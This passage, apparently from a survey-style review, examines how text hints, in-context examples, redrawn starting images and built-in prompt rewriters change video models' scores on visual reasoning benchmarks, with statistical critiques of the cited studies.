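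The effect of text hints varied widely by category. On tasks such as mazes, hints raised Veo 3.1's score by 24.0 points and Sora 2's by 21.9. On plane geometry, where the model has to draw extra lines on a figure, they lowered the scores of five of the seven models, with Sora 2 falling by 19.2 points. This may be because a route is easy to describe as a list of directions, while the position of a line in a figure is harder to describe. Each category has only about 19 problems, so the individual changes are imprecise.

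In Qi and colleagues' tests, text hints lowered average consistency for four of the seven models, raised it for two and left Kling's unchanged. These averages do not support their conclusion that hints consistently make videos less coherent, or their statement that consistency fell for all seven models. Consistency did fall for all seven in one of the 16 categories, which covers objects interacting over time. But if each change were independent and equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least one category would show seven falls about 12% of the time.

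Their examples are better evidence that hints can have side effects. In one video, the model added a second elf to make the movement described in the hint. Wan 2.2 made the same mistake without any hint in Newman and colleagues' tests, so the hint may not be the only cause. A duplicate can spoil the scene but still raise the reasoning score by completing the listed step.

Visual hints can show a position without describing it in words, but models sometimes treat them as part of the scene. In one case, an arrow meant to show a direction became a curved path in the video. Qi and colleagues conclude that these hints help with structured tasks, such as operating a computer interface or moving a robot arm, and are less reliable for fine details. Among the six models other than Veo 3.1, four gained between 5 and 20 points on the interface tasks and two did not change, which fits this conclusion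 well. The robot results do not fit it well, because three of the six models improved and three got worse, the same split as for counting objects and finding small details.

In a small test on Frozen Lake, scores did not clearly rise as hints were added. Qi and colleagues gave Sora 2 more and more arrows or written directions and made ten videos at each stage. Most stages scored above the 23% reached without hints, but averages of ten videos are too noisy to show whether any stage was better than the one before.

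### Training a language model to supply the solution

Writing an oracle prompt requires knowing the answer. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* introduces Vid-PRE, a vision-language model that tries to work out the answer itself. It takes the starting image and the user's prompt, reasons about the task in writing, and produces a new prompt for the video model. The stated aim is to move the reasoning from the video model to the language model, leaving the video model mainly to render.

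The researchers trained Vid-PRE in two stages. First, they trained an existing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 20,000 examples of reasoning and rewritten prompts. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these examples, and an evaluator with access to the correct outcome kept only those it rated at least 4 out of 5. Then they used reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts from ten difficult tasks. Vid-PRE wrote several versions of each prompt, and the training favoured those with the highest marks. The marks depended only on the text and the starting image, so this stage did not require generating any videos.

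One mark was for the correctness of the solution. A rewrite that only added general constraints, such as a fixed background or smooth motion, got a neutral 3 out of 5. A rewrite could get a 4 or 5 only if it added correct "task-critical" details, which in a maze or a sudoku are the answer itself. The marking instructions list exact moves or paths, which number goes in which cell, and which puzzle piece goes in which slot as examples of these details.

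Vid-PRE has to infer the solution from the picture and can get it wrong, unlike the writer of an oracle prompt, so a solution in its prompt does not mean that the test answers leaked. But the video model may receive a solution that it did not find. The score therefore measures what the two models can do together, and crediting an improvement to better reasoning by the video model would be misleading.

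The improvements are large on *V-ReasonBench*, which checks only the last frame. The scores below are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Video model | Original prompt | Built-in rewriter | Vid-PRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 26.7% | – | 44.5% |
| Wan 2.5 | 31.3% | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| Wan 2.6 Flash | 32.1% | 39.5% | 52.6% |

About half of Wan 2.2's gain comes from the spatial tasks, where it produced the right final picture 1.3% of the time with the original prompts and 36.3% of the time with Vid-PRE. Someone who tested only the original prompts could easily have concluded that Wan 2.2 could hardly do these tasks.

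On structured problem-solving, Wan 2.2 improved by 4.6 points, while Wan 2.6 Flash improved by 18.6. Vid-PRE does not adapt its prompts to the video model, so both models received the same kind of help. Wan 2.6 Flash was probably better at following or drawing the solutions. HunyuanVideo 1.5's small gain from oracle prompts is consistent with this.

The researchers also tested which marks mattered during the second stage of training. The table shows Wan 2.2's scores on *V-ReasonBench*.

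| Training of Vid-PRE | Score |
|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.3% |
| Second stage, with marks for matching the user's intent and the image | 38.5% |
| Second stage, with marks for a correct solution | 43.4% |
| Second stage, with all of these marks | 44.5% |

When the second stage gave no marks for a correct solution, it made the results slightly worse, so its benefit came mainly from better solutions in the prompts. The first stage accounts for about three quarters of the total gain, which is harder to explain because the training examples had to lead to the correct outcome but also described the scene and the rules more clearly. Removing only the solutions from Vid-PRE's prompts would separate the two effects.

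These gains seem to conflict with the limited effect of oracle prompts in VGI-Bench, though scoring may explain part of the difference. *V-ReasonBench* only requires the correct answer in the last frame, whereas VGI-Bench also requires valid intermediate steps. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* has its own benchmark, VWG-Bench, which also scores the process. There, Vid-PRE raised Wan 2.2's average from 2.13 to 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 5, a gain of about a tenth of the scale's range. The tasks differ too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

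### Showing an example when words fail

Hochlehnert and colleagues gave video models solved examples along with the written instruction. They call this in-context learning, a term from language model research for when a model adapts to examples in its input without further training. These examples usually show answers for other pictures or videos, whereas an oracle prompt contains the answer to the problem at hand.

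Their main test is a transformation that scrambles the colours of an image. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (r, g and b) between 0 and 255, and the new values are

r′ = 255 − b, g′ = g, b′ = (r + 128) mod 256.

The last expression adds 128 to the red value and subtracts 256 if the result is 256 or more. A pixel with the values (200, 50, 30) therefore becomes (225, 50, 72).

The prompt always included a written description of the rule, with or without examples. The formats differed in how the prompt arranged any examples, for instance as separate files or in a grid, and in whether the model had to edit a video, extend it, fill in part of it or make a new one. Error was the squared difference between the model's colours and the correct ones, as a percentage of what it would be if the model changed nothing. With the description alone, Gemini Omni 1.1's error on images was above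 100% in almost every format, so it usually did worse than leaving the picture as it was. Adding a single example lowered the error in 31 of 32 formats.

The written rule is not easy to follow, though Hochlehnert and colleagues consider it complete. It describes the new blue channel as a "180-degree color phase shift" of the old red one. This means a shift of 128, half of the 256-value cycle, but a reader could also take it to mean a change of hue. A prompt with the formula itself would be a fairer test of whether Omni 1.1 can follow a written rule.

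The result also does not prove that the model learned the rule from the example. An example with only the scrambled output helped nearly as much as one with both the input and the output. The output alone cannot show which old colour became which new one, so the example probably helped in large part by showing the model what kind of picture to produce. Researchers call this effect task recognition, as opposed to task learning, in which the model works out the rule from the examples. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that error rates for different numbers of examples cannot fully separate the two.

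The benefit of extra examples is much clearer for images than for video. Four examples worked better than one in 28 of 32 image formats but only 20 of 32 video formats. If extra examples made no difference and the formats were independent, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about 20% of the time.

### Which tasks benefit from examples

Examples are particularly useful when the correct output depends on an arbitrary convention. A map of surface normals, for instance, uses colour to show which way each surface faces, and many colour codes would work. The right code is difficult to describe in words, but one finished map shows it. Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 both produced substantially better maps when given examples, and most of the improvement came from the first one. They also improved at marking the joints of a moving person, where the example shows what the markers look like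 and where to put the output.

The gain was smaller for depth estimation, probably because an example had less to improve. The scoring corrects for differences in the scale and offset of the depth values, so a model loses fewer points for not knowing the exact convention.

Another large gain was in video object segmentation, but the example was the correct mask for the first frame of the same video. The mask identifies the target, which is hard to do in words if the scene contains several similar objects. It also provides part of the answer, since the model only has to continue the mask through the remaining frames.

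Examples helped less consistently on reasoning tasks. On a set of 50 varied tasks, the error fell only slightly, and the 95% confidence intervals with five examples still overlapped those with none. On mazes, Omni 1.1's improvement became statistically significant only with five examples. A solved maze shows what the video should look like, but the model still has to find the route through the next one. Hochlehnert and colleagues do not expect examples to give a model entirely new abilities.

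Examples did improve both models' results on one reasoning task, even though the prompt stated the exact rule. In this task, the model updates a grid of black and white cells seven times, and the rule determines each cell's new colour. As in the colour test, the examples helped the models apply an instruction they already had. Here they may have helped by showing how to lay out the steps in the video.

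More examples can also make the results worse. The error on a rendered version of the bucket test was lowest with two or three examples, and Seedance 2.5 did best on the grid task with one. Hochlehnert and colleagues often saw models mix elements from several examples, such as the layout of one scene and the motion of another. When the examples and the new problem share a single grid of pictures, each added example leaves fewer pixels for the problem.

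Because the best number of examples varies, how researchers choose it affects the comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that for most tasks, some setting with examples beats having none. But if one to five examples were each exactly as good as none, at least one of those five settings would still beat the no-example setting five times out of six by chance. Chance alone cannot explain large drops in error, such as those on surface normals, but it could explain some of the smaller gains on reasoning tasks. Choosing the number of examples on one set of problems and testing it on another would avoid this bias.

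## Changing the picture instead of the words

Besides giving a video model solved examples as extra pictures, researchers can redraw the starting image and leave the task the same. Geirhos and colleagues call this visual prompt engineering. It is the main subject of their paper, and they tested alternative text prompts mostly for comparison. They report that video models do better with realistic scenes than with abstract drawings. The effect is probably real, but their main experiment changed more than the picture.

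### Redrawing a task in three steps

First, a person or a language model describes an edit in words. An image editor then applies the edit to each starting image, usually making several attempts. Finally, a vision-language model can pick the attempt that best preserves the original layout.

For the bucket test, in which a ball rolls down ramps into one of three buckets, the researchers wrote the editing instructions themselves. They asked for a realistic photograph with a small red billiard ball in place of the white circle and a wooden shelf board in place of each black line, with the same length, angle and position. Nano Banana Pro made five versions of each picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one. The researchers then checked that the edits had not made the problem easier.

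Such checks matter because a small error in the picture can change the correct answer. A board that is slightly too short could send the ball into another bucket, and a gap in a hedge opens a new route through a maze. When Hochlehnert and colleagues redrew 150 mazes as hedge mazes with gravel paths, they generated several candidates for each and selected the final pictures by hand.

### The rolling ball

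The bucket test has 100 pictures, and the researchers made ten videos per picture in each style. A random guess is right 33.3% of the time.

| Model | Sketch | Realistic scene |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 41.3% | 59.3% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 56.3% | 67.5% |
| Wan 2.2 (5B version, English prompt) | Close to chance | 42.3% |

Each score is based on 1,000 videos, so random variation between videos cannot explain gains of 11 or 18 points. The number of pictures is a bigger limitation. If a model always succeeded on some pictures and always failed on the rest, ten videos of a picture would be no more informative than one, and the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points instead of 2. In that extreme case, Veo 3.1's gain would still be 2.6 standard errors above zero, but Omni Flash's would be only 1.6.

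For Veo 3.1, redrawing the pictures helped more than repeated attempts. A majority vote over 20 videos of a sketch was right 50.0% of the time. A single video of a realistic scene was right more often than that, and a vote over 20 realistic videos was right 68.0% of the time. Five edits and the check cost about $0.40 in total, compared with $3.20 for one video. Geirhos and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, making one video from each of many redrawn versions generally worked better than making repeated videos from the same version.

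### What else changed

An appendix to the paper describes three other differences between the sketch test and the realistic one. The table also includes a control with unnatural textures, in which the scene has depth but its surfaces look nothing like real materials.

| | Sketch | Unnatural textures | Realistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Original, 33 words | New, 57 words | New, 57 words |
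| Buckets in the picture | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Scorer | Looks for changes in each bucket area | Probably tracks the red ball | Tracks the red ball |

The new prompt adds that there is a single ball, that it never moves up, and that nothing else in the scene changes. It also repeats the ban on camera movement in capital letters. These additions target errors that the researchers think realistic pictures prevent, such as objects appearing or changing shape, so the prompt could account for part of the gain.

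The researchers removed the buckets so that a prompt rewriter could not name the right one. The ball now only has to fall into the correct third of the picture, which may be easier to draw because there is no bucket edge for the ball to bounce off. But the change could also put the realistic version at a disadvantage, since a rewriter could still give away the answer for a sketch.

The two scoring programs make different mistakes. On sketches, the program picks the first bucket area that changes much more than it did in the preceding frames, whether or not the ball caused the change. It could count a stray object appearing in a bucket as the ball landing. On realistic scenes, the program follows the red ball and, if the ball never lands, assigns it to the nearest bucket area. The appendix mentions no such fallback for sketches. If the fallback were no better than a random guess, it could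 add 18 points only if the sketch program had found no landing in 54% of the videos, which is nearly all of the 58.7% that Veo 3.1 got wrong. The fallback is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The unnatural-textures control addresses much of this concern. It used the new prompt and probably shared the other two changes, since the prompt refers to a red ball that drops to the ground. Most models still did not score significantly higher on it than on the sketches, so these changes together were evidently not enough to raise their scores.

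However, the control does not rule out that the new prompt helped. Strange textures may confuse a model and cancel out the benefit of clearer instructions. The new prompt also mentions "wooden boards", which fits the realistic scenes better than boards with an unnatural surface. A more direct test would use the sketches with the new prompt, a red ball, no buckets and the same scoring program, which would take another 1,000 videos per model. The control makes it likely that realism helped, but it does not show how many of the 18 points came from realism.

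A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the problem. Geirhos and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro propose 20 new visual styles for ten of the bucket pictures, kept the text prompt fixed and used one judge throughout. Most styles did not substantially improve Veo 3.1's success rate, but one raised it from 57% to 73%. If all 20 were no better than the original, a score that high would occur less than 2% of the time, so that style probably helped. Its true rate may be somewhat lower, because it was the best of 20. The other styles are weak evidence against realism, since the instructions asked for varied artistic styles and not specifically for photographs.

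### Image generators do not benefit consistently

The researchers also gave the sketches and the realistic scenes to image generators, which had to draw the ball in its final position. One generator also answered in words.

| Model and type of answer | Sketch | Realistic scene |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro, picture | 45% | 50% |
| Nano Banana 2, picture | 37% | 21% |
| Nano Banana 2, words | 58% | 50% |

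The answers in words got worse with the redrawn scenes. They should have improved if redrawing had made the physics problem easier, so this supports the researchers' view that the realistic scenes were not easier in general. But the evidence comes from only one model, and each score is for the best prompt found for that combination of model, answer type and picture style.

Nano Banana 2 scored 21%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Poor physical reasoning alone would not normally produce such a low score, so many of its pictures probably failed to show a clear answer.

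Geirhos and colleagues suggest that image generators are trained on a wider range of styles, including sketches, whereas video models are trained mostly on realistic footage. If so, a realistic scene would bring the task closer to the video model's training data but help an image generator little. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not examine the training data of either type of model.

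### Keeping the scene intact

Realistic pictures may help because video models are less likely to corrupt them. The researchers tested this with a scene in which a red object and a blue one move along two paths until they meet. They made the scene more realistic in three steps, from coloured circles on dashed lines to rail wagons on tracks, and generated 100 videos with Veo 3.1 at each stage. People then judged whether anything had appeared, vanished or changed shape without reason.

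None of the 100 videos made from the original drawing passed, while 59 of the 100 made from the fully realistic scene did (exact 95% confidence interval 49% to 69%). The pass rate rose with each step towards realism. The text prompt changed too, from circles and dashed lines to wagons and tracks, but the new nouns probably don't explain such a large and steady gain. People may also notice a deformed circle more easily than a small flaw in a detailed train, which would exaggerate the difference.

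The test measures whether the scene stays intact, not whether the model solves a problem, but an intact scene is important for most visual tasks. If a ramp disappears halfway through a video, the ball may end up in the wrong bucket even if the model handles gravity well.

Other studies have found similar damage in abstract scenes. Cai and colleagues tested models on puzzles in which the starting image shows solved examples next to a new problem, and the video models often altered the examples during the video. The best image generator scored 28.07%, more than twice the best video model's score. Some models also add textures and objects, which *V-ReasonBench* attributes to a "creative bias" from training on visually rich videos. A model may fill in a plain white background as if the scene were unfinished.

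Geirhos and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that abstract pictures are familiar to video models but are associated with cartoons, where objects often appear from nowhere. Both explanations predict more errors in drawings, so the consistency test cannot distinguish between them.

Some successful edits had little to do with realism. Performance on one maze improved when the maze looked like an arcade game with a faint pixel texture. For sorting numbers, helpful edits included dark backgrounds, larger digits and a border around each number, all of which make the digits easier to see and follow. A dark background was also the most successful edit for joining dots, but it is listed as an edit to avoid for target search.

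### Pictures against words

To compare the two approaches, the researchers tested 20 redrawn versions of four tasks alongside the 20 alternative text prompts for each.

| Task | Original | Best text prompt | Best picture | Average of the 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting three numbers | 4% | 86% | 76% | Pictures clearly better |
| Target search | About 3–4% | Improved | Improved | Pictures clearly better |
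| Joining dots | About 3–4% | Generally low | Generally low | Low for both |
| Ball and buckets | 57% | No substantial gain | 73% | No substantial gain for either |

On sorting, the best text prompt succeeded in 43 of 50 videos and the best picture in 38, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.3). The averages are more informative than these best results. Someone who can afford to test only one or two new versions of these tasks should probably change the picture, but a new answer event may work just as well for someone who can afford to test 20.

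The researchers report that changing both the words and the picture worked less well than changing the picture alone. This is not true of the best versions on sorting, where changing both reached 82% and changing only the picture reached 76%, but it may be true of the averages.

Redrawing a picture can also make the problem easier. Judging by its scoring rules, one redrawn version of target search turned the circles into light bulbs and the distracting squares into coloured gels. The task in the text prompt is to make the two blue balls glow. Bulbs normally glow and squares of gel do not, so the new picture helps to rule out the squares.

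When the researchers edited pictures one concept at a time, the hints were more obvious than when they edited words. The edits they list as helpful for target search include enlarging the two targets, making only the targets three-dimensional, and fading or greying out everything else, all of which show the model which objects to choose. For joining dots, they suggest faint guidelines between matching circles. Many of these edits supply part of the solution, although Geirhos and colleagues present them as ways to guide the model's attention without changing the core problem. Any gain from them is therefore weak evidence that the model could find the targets or match the colours by itself.

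The sorting edits don't have this problem, but the reported result for them is too generous. Editing one concept at a time reduced the error rate by 100% when the researchers picked the best of 20 versions separately for each picture. Each version had only three videos per picture. If every version had a true success rate of 50%, the chance that at least one of the 20 would succeed three times out of three is

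1 − (1 − 0.5³)^20 ≈ 93%.

All five pictures would reach a perfect score about 70% of the time, even though the model still failed in half of its videos.

Changing the picture can also affect the automatic judge. When the researchers laid a fixed grid over finished maze videos, Gemini's agreement with a person rose from 76% to 85%. The same grid slightly lowered agreement on Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of a jammed car park. A redrawn task may therefore score differently partly because the judge assesses it more or less reliably.

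### Turning realistic scenes into line drawings

He and colleagues started from realistic scenes instead. They made line-drawn versions of seven VGI-Bench tasks, including mazes and jigsaw puzzles, and tested Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 on both styles. The models' ranking changed noticeably between styles, and the open models, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5, were especially sensitive to the change. Line drawings also led to more collapsed scenes and broken rules.

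If models rank differently on line drawings than on realistic scenes, a researcher who chooses a model by its score on line drawings may choose the wrong one for realistic scenes. A uniform drop of ten points on line drawings would not cause this problem, because the best model would still score highest.

Some of the reordering could be noise, however, because models with close scores can swap places without any change of style. He and colleagues separately compared the same five models' scores on half of the task instances with their scores on all of them. They state that the ranking stayed the same, but HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored slightly higher than Wan 2.2 on the full set (14.7 against 14.3) and lower on the half (11.7 against 14.0).

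The prompt may also have matched one image style better than the other. The standard maze prompt describes a toy car, but in the drawings that the researchers turned into realistic mazes, a blue circle marks the car. They do not mention adapting the prompts for the line-drawn versions.

### Whether to test on sketches

Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing video models on realistic pictures instead of abstract ones whenever feasible. They compare testing on abstract pictures to measuring how fast a fish can swim on land. A low score on a sketch, they argue, is often only a lower bound on what the model can do. Hochlehnert and colleagues followed this advice for their mazes and ball test but did not publish scores on the original sketches for comparison.

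The recommendation makes sense for testing whether a model can predict a ball's path at all, but less so for testing how robust that ability is. Someone who understands how balls roll can work with a white circle and black lines, so a model that needs wood grain and a billiard ball has a narrower ability. Geirhos and colleagues accept this point, calling the preference for realism "clearly suboptimal" and comparing it to the way early language models depended on exact phrasing.

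Abstract tests also have practical advantages. A program can generate thousands of them with known answers, whereas each realistic version needs an image editor and a check for mistakes. Skills learned on abstract pictures can also carry over to realistic ones. He et al. tested a version of Wan 2.2 that other researchers had trained on a million abstract examples. On realistic tasks that closely resembled the training tasks, it scored 55.8, compared with 15.3 for the original model. On tasks with no close match, it scored 35.4, compared with 29.2. The gains varied across models, and a similarly trained Wan 2.1 got slightly worse on these tasks.

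Changing the picture can also reveal that a high score was misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answers in words, correctly named the bucket the ball would fall into in 96% of the original sketches. Geirhos and colleagues then turned the buckets upside down, so that the ball would not fall into any of them. Accuracy dropped to 4%, although the model recognised upside-down buckets every time when asked about them directly. It made the same mistake in a realistic version, so the abstract style was not the cause.

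*Reasoning via Video* varies the textures of walls, paths and obstacles in its VR-Bench mazes to test whether a model can solve mazes that look different, rather than to find a favourable style. Researchers could do the same with the bucket test by reporting separate scores for sketches, photographs and unnatural textures, using the same text prompt and scoring program for all three.

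## How prompts are rewritten before the video model sees them

Many commercial services pass the user's prompt through a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or changes the prompt before the video model receives it. Developers add rewriters because video models work best with text that resembles their training captions. As a result, the video model may receive different words even when every version of a test uses the same prompt.

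### Learning from captions

A video model learns what words mean from clips paired with captions. In *Waver*, Yifu Zhang, Hao Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training a separate model to caption the training clips for a ByteDance video model. The captioning model writes long English captions covering the subjects, their actions in order, the background, the style and the camera movement. One sample caption describes a scene with two people and two dogs in well over 100 words, which is very different from a short command such as "reflect this pattern".

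Training captions can also tie a phrase to a visual style. In *Waver*, each training caption began with a style label, such as anime or game footage. Adding "3D animation" to the start of a prompt then changed the look of the whole video. The long maze prompt that several studies share begins by asking for "a 2D animation", which could have a similar effect in a model trained this way, though nobody appears to have tested it.

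Video models also learn errors from their training captions. Captioning models often confuse left and right, because their own training data rarely makes clear whether "left" means the viewer's left or that of a person in the video. A video model trained on these captions may misinterpret a prompt about the right-hand side of a grid.

In *Boogu-Image-0.1*, the Boogu Team (2026) gave their image generator two Chinese prompts for a dragon and a phoenix in paper-cut style. The prompts were identical except that one included the character for "and". The pictures looked markedly different. According to the team, the extra character broke up a four-character idiom that the model had learned as a unit. However, one pair of pictures is weak evidence, since random noise can also change a picture a great deal.

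### What Waver's rewriter adds

*Waver* uses an existing language model, GPT-4.1, to rewrite prompts. The rewriter receives several training captions as examples and adds details about the camera, appearance, background and actions. It also adds more action if the prompt has too little to fill the clip, so the instructions for 10-second videos produce longer prompts than those for 5-second videos.

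In one example, the user asks for a busy railway platform filmed at a lower frame rate, so that the crowd seems to speed past a single person reading a book. The rewritten prompt is more than twice as long. It dresses the person in a blue jacket and dark trousers, adds benches and signs, and makes the camera pan gently across the scene. It also omits the lower frame rate and describes the passengers as hurrying instead.

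The team found that rewriting made videos richer and more attractive, but they support this only with examples, not scores. What the rewriter adds could also ruin a visual test. For example, a gentle pan breaks a rule that the camera must stay still, and an extra action can change the puzzle. A good rewriter would keep an explicit ban on camera movement, but a tester who cannot read the rewritten prompt cannot check that it did.

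### When the rewriter solves the problem

A rewriter that understands the task can also put the answer into the prompt. Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in *Thinking with Video*, where they gave video models written questions, including school maths problems. The question appeared in both the prompt and the starting image, and the video had to give the answer both in writing and in the soundtrack.

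OpenAI's Sora 2 gave the right spoken answer to 98.9% of problems from GSM8K, a school maths dataset. It did equally well on new problems with different numbers, so it had probably not memorised the answers. But when the researchers examined 115 videos with correct written and spoken answers, taken from all the written tasks, only 14% showed a fully correct solution, and 43% had unreadable or incorrect working.

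Tong and colleagues suspected that a rewriter had supplied the answers. They could not control Sora 2's rewriter, so they tested Wan 2.5, which has a setting to turn rewriting on or off.

| Questions | Written answer, rewriter off | Written answer, rewriter on | Spoken answer, rewriter off | Spoken answer, rewriter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% | 78.4% | 0% | 31.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0% | 74.1% | 0% | 50.0% |
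| MMMU (questions with pictures) | 2.0% | 47.0% | 0% | 14.0% |

In one problem, a park has 6 girls and twice as many boys, and the task is to find the number of children. The rewriter turned this into a description of a hand writing "Girls = 6", followed by the number of boys, the total and "The answer is 18", so Wan 2.5 only had to draw the text.

Wan 2.5's performance evidently depended mostly on its rewriter, but the scores of 0% are poor evidence about the video model's own ability to answer the questions. Random guesses on MMLU's four-option questions would be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 0% suggests that the videos showed no clear answer. For the problem about the park, Wan 2.5 without its rewriter copied the placeholder "(final answer)" from the prompt onto the whiteboard. The rewriter therefore helped both by solving the problem and by describing what the video should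 show. Testing a rewriter that described the scene without solving the problem would separate these two effects.

Tong and colleagues made this comparison only for written questions, and some of their visual results are hard to attribute to a rewriter. In one puzzle, the model has to extend three lines and mark which of five points they meet at. Sora 2 marked the right point in 88% of cases, based on a majority vote over the frames of each video. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right 16% to 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance, so a rewriter of similar ability could not have supplied the answer. Sora 2's spoken answers to this puzzle were also right only 22% of the time. However, the gap between Sora 2 and the other models was larger on this puzzle than on any of the other 20 types, and across all 21, Sora 2 averaged 40.2% and Claude 35.1%.

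### What the check on Veo leaves open

Google's service for Veo also uses a rewriter, and Wiedemer and colleagues treat the rewriter and the video model as a single system. They say the rewriter, a language model, probably solved some tasks, such as a sudoku. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the starting image for robot navigation, maze and symmetry tasks, and found that it could not reliably solve them on its own.

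This makes it unlikely that the rewriter found most of the solutions to those three tasks. But a rewriter that is unreliable on one attempt may still contribute to a score based on ten. For example, one that found the right route through a maze on 10% of independent attempts would find it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. The effect on the score would be smaller, because the video model would still have to follow the route.

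The model that rewrites Veo's prompts may also not be Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer rewriter could be much better at the tasks. On the original bucket sketches, Geirhos and colleagues measured 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This kind of check therefore needs repeating whenever the rewriter changes.

Even a rewriter that cannot solve a task can change how the prompt describes it. It might expand "reflect this pattern" and "fill in the cells" into very different descriptions, or make two different prompts more alike. The range from 4% to 68% on the symmetry task is therefore a result for Veo 3 together with its rewriter and does not show how sensitive the video model alone is to wording. If the rewriter rewrites the prompt anew for each request, some of the variation between videos made from the same prompt may also come from differences in the rewritten text.

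### When rewriting lowers the score

Geirhos and colleagues tested the smaller version of Wan 2.2 on the realistic bucket test, with and without its rewriter. They first removed the buckets so that a rewriter could not name the right one. The model scored 37.7% with the rewriter. Without it, the model scored 42.3% with an English prompt and 43.3% with a Chinese one.

Random guessing gives 33.3%, so rewriting cut the model's lead over chance by about half. If each score comes from 1,000 independent videos, the 4.6-point gap from the English prompt has a p-value of about 0.04, which is moderate evidence of harm on one task.

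Built-in rewriters had the opposite effect on *V-ReasonBench*, where they raised the scores of Wan 2.5 and Wan 2.6 Flash by 7 to 10 points. On school maths, Wan 2.5's score for written answers rose by 78 points. One plausible explanation is that a rewriter helps most when it can put the answer into words, which is easier for a sum than for the path of a rolling ball. This explanation is tentative because the models and rewriters also differ between these tests.

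The Boogu Team argue that a well-designed rewriter can only help because it leaves a clear prompt essentially unchanged, but their own results suggest that this is hard to do. They tested the fast version of their image generator on GenEval, which checks whether pictures match simple descriptions. With rewriting, the score for counting objects rose from 0.85 to 0.88 and the score for placing them correctly fell from 0.86 to 0.70, while the overall score stayed at 0.84. The team consider GenEval a poor guide to which pictures people prefer, but correct placement is essential in most visual tasks.

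### Turning the rewriter off or reading its output

Users can turn off rewriting with a switch in Google's web console, according to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*. The Chinese version of the page, *關閉 Vertex AI 版 Veo 的提示重寫器*, includes a setting called "enhancePrompt" for requests sent by a program. However, Runware, which resells access to video models, says in its documentation that users can disable the rewriter for Veo 2 but not Veo 3, so it is unclear whether the setting works for every version of Veo.

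Google's service accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random noise, so testers could send the same prompt and seed with rewriting on and off. If the two videos are the same, the setting probably has no effect. Different videos would be harder to interpret, because a rewriter that runs even with the setting off might produce new text for each request.

The rewritten prompt can also be hard to obtain. Google's image generator Imagen returns it only if the original has fewer than 30 words, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Many test prompts are longer, including the original bucket prompt and the long maze prompt. Researchers can avoid this problem with open models by running them without a rewriter or by saving the rewriter's output.

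### Training a model to depend less on wording

*VARI* (Zhu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) trains the video model to give consistent results when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning does not, instead of using a rewriter to adapt the prompt to the model. For example, the bench should be behind the boy whether the prompt describes a boy reading in front of a bench or a bench behind a boy reading.

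The researchers started with 5,000 video prompts. A language model rewrote each one, a second model checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and four rewrites were kept alongside the original. Human reviewers accepted 190 of the 200 rewrites they checked. HunyuanVideo 1.5 then generated a video from each of the five wordings with each of four seeds, making 100,000 videos in total. Because the wordings used the same seeds, a difference between two videos with the same seed was more likely to come from the text.

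Another model checked whether each video contained the required objects, relations and actions, without seeing the wording that had produced it. In the first stage of training, the video model learned to produce the same successful videos from all five wordings. The training error is an average over the wordings, which splits into two parts:

(1/5) Σ |vᵢ − u|² = |v̄ − u|² + (1/5) Σ |vᵢ − v̄|²

Here vᵢ is the model's prediction with wording i, v̄ is the average of the five predictions, and u is the correct prediction for the successful video. The last term measures how much the predictions differ between wordings, so reducing the error also reduces these differences. In the second stage, the model learned to prefer successful videos to failed ones, prioritizing pairs with the same seed and different wordings.

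The results were better on two general tests of text-to-video models, T2V-CompBench and VBench, which the researchers extended with five wordings per prompt. The score for the weakest wording was 2.45 points higher on T2V-CompBench and 3.55 points higher on VBench than with the strongest alternative training methods. The gap between the best and worst wordings shrank by 30.5% and 32.2%, respectively. The trained model therefore still gives different results for different wordings, though some of the remaining gap is probably noise.

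Zhu and colleagues did not test visual puzzles, and their prompts did not include a starting image. The method also needs successful videos to learn from, which may be scarce for puzzles. If each video has a 4% chance of success, the chance that all 20 videos for a puzzle fail is 0.96^20, or about 44%. Researchers could get more successful examples by starting with easier puzzles or using a program to draw correct solutions.

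### Whether identical prompts are fair

Researchers often give every model the same prompt to avoid favouring one. The Boogu Team argue that this is "often unfair", because models learn from captions in different styles. A prompt may closely resemble one model's training captions but differ from another's. Developers also tune models towards different kinds of pictures, such as photographs or illustrations. The team therefore recommend adapting the prompt to each model.

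The reasoning is sound, but the team do not measure how often adapted prompts would change a ranking. Adapted prompts can also introduce bias if researchers put more work into one model's prompt than another's. In their own comparison of nine image generators, the team gave every model the same 1,200 prompts and had people vote on the pictures without knowing which model had made them.

Letting each system use its own rewriter is easier to defend when comparing complete systems than when comparing the video models inside them. Each rewriter can adapt the same user prompt to its own model, and a system with a poor rewriter deserves a lower score. Without rewriters, a shared prompt could favour the model whose training captions it resembles. Researchers who want to compare the video models themselves would need to turn off the rewriters and test several wordings on each model.

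## What a score from a chosen prompt supports

Wiedemer and colleagues describe their Veo 3 results as "best-effort estimates" from carefully chosen prompts. They argue that each score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### The lower-bound argument

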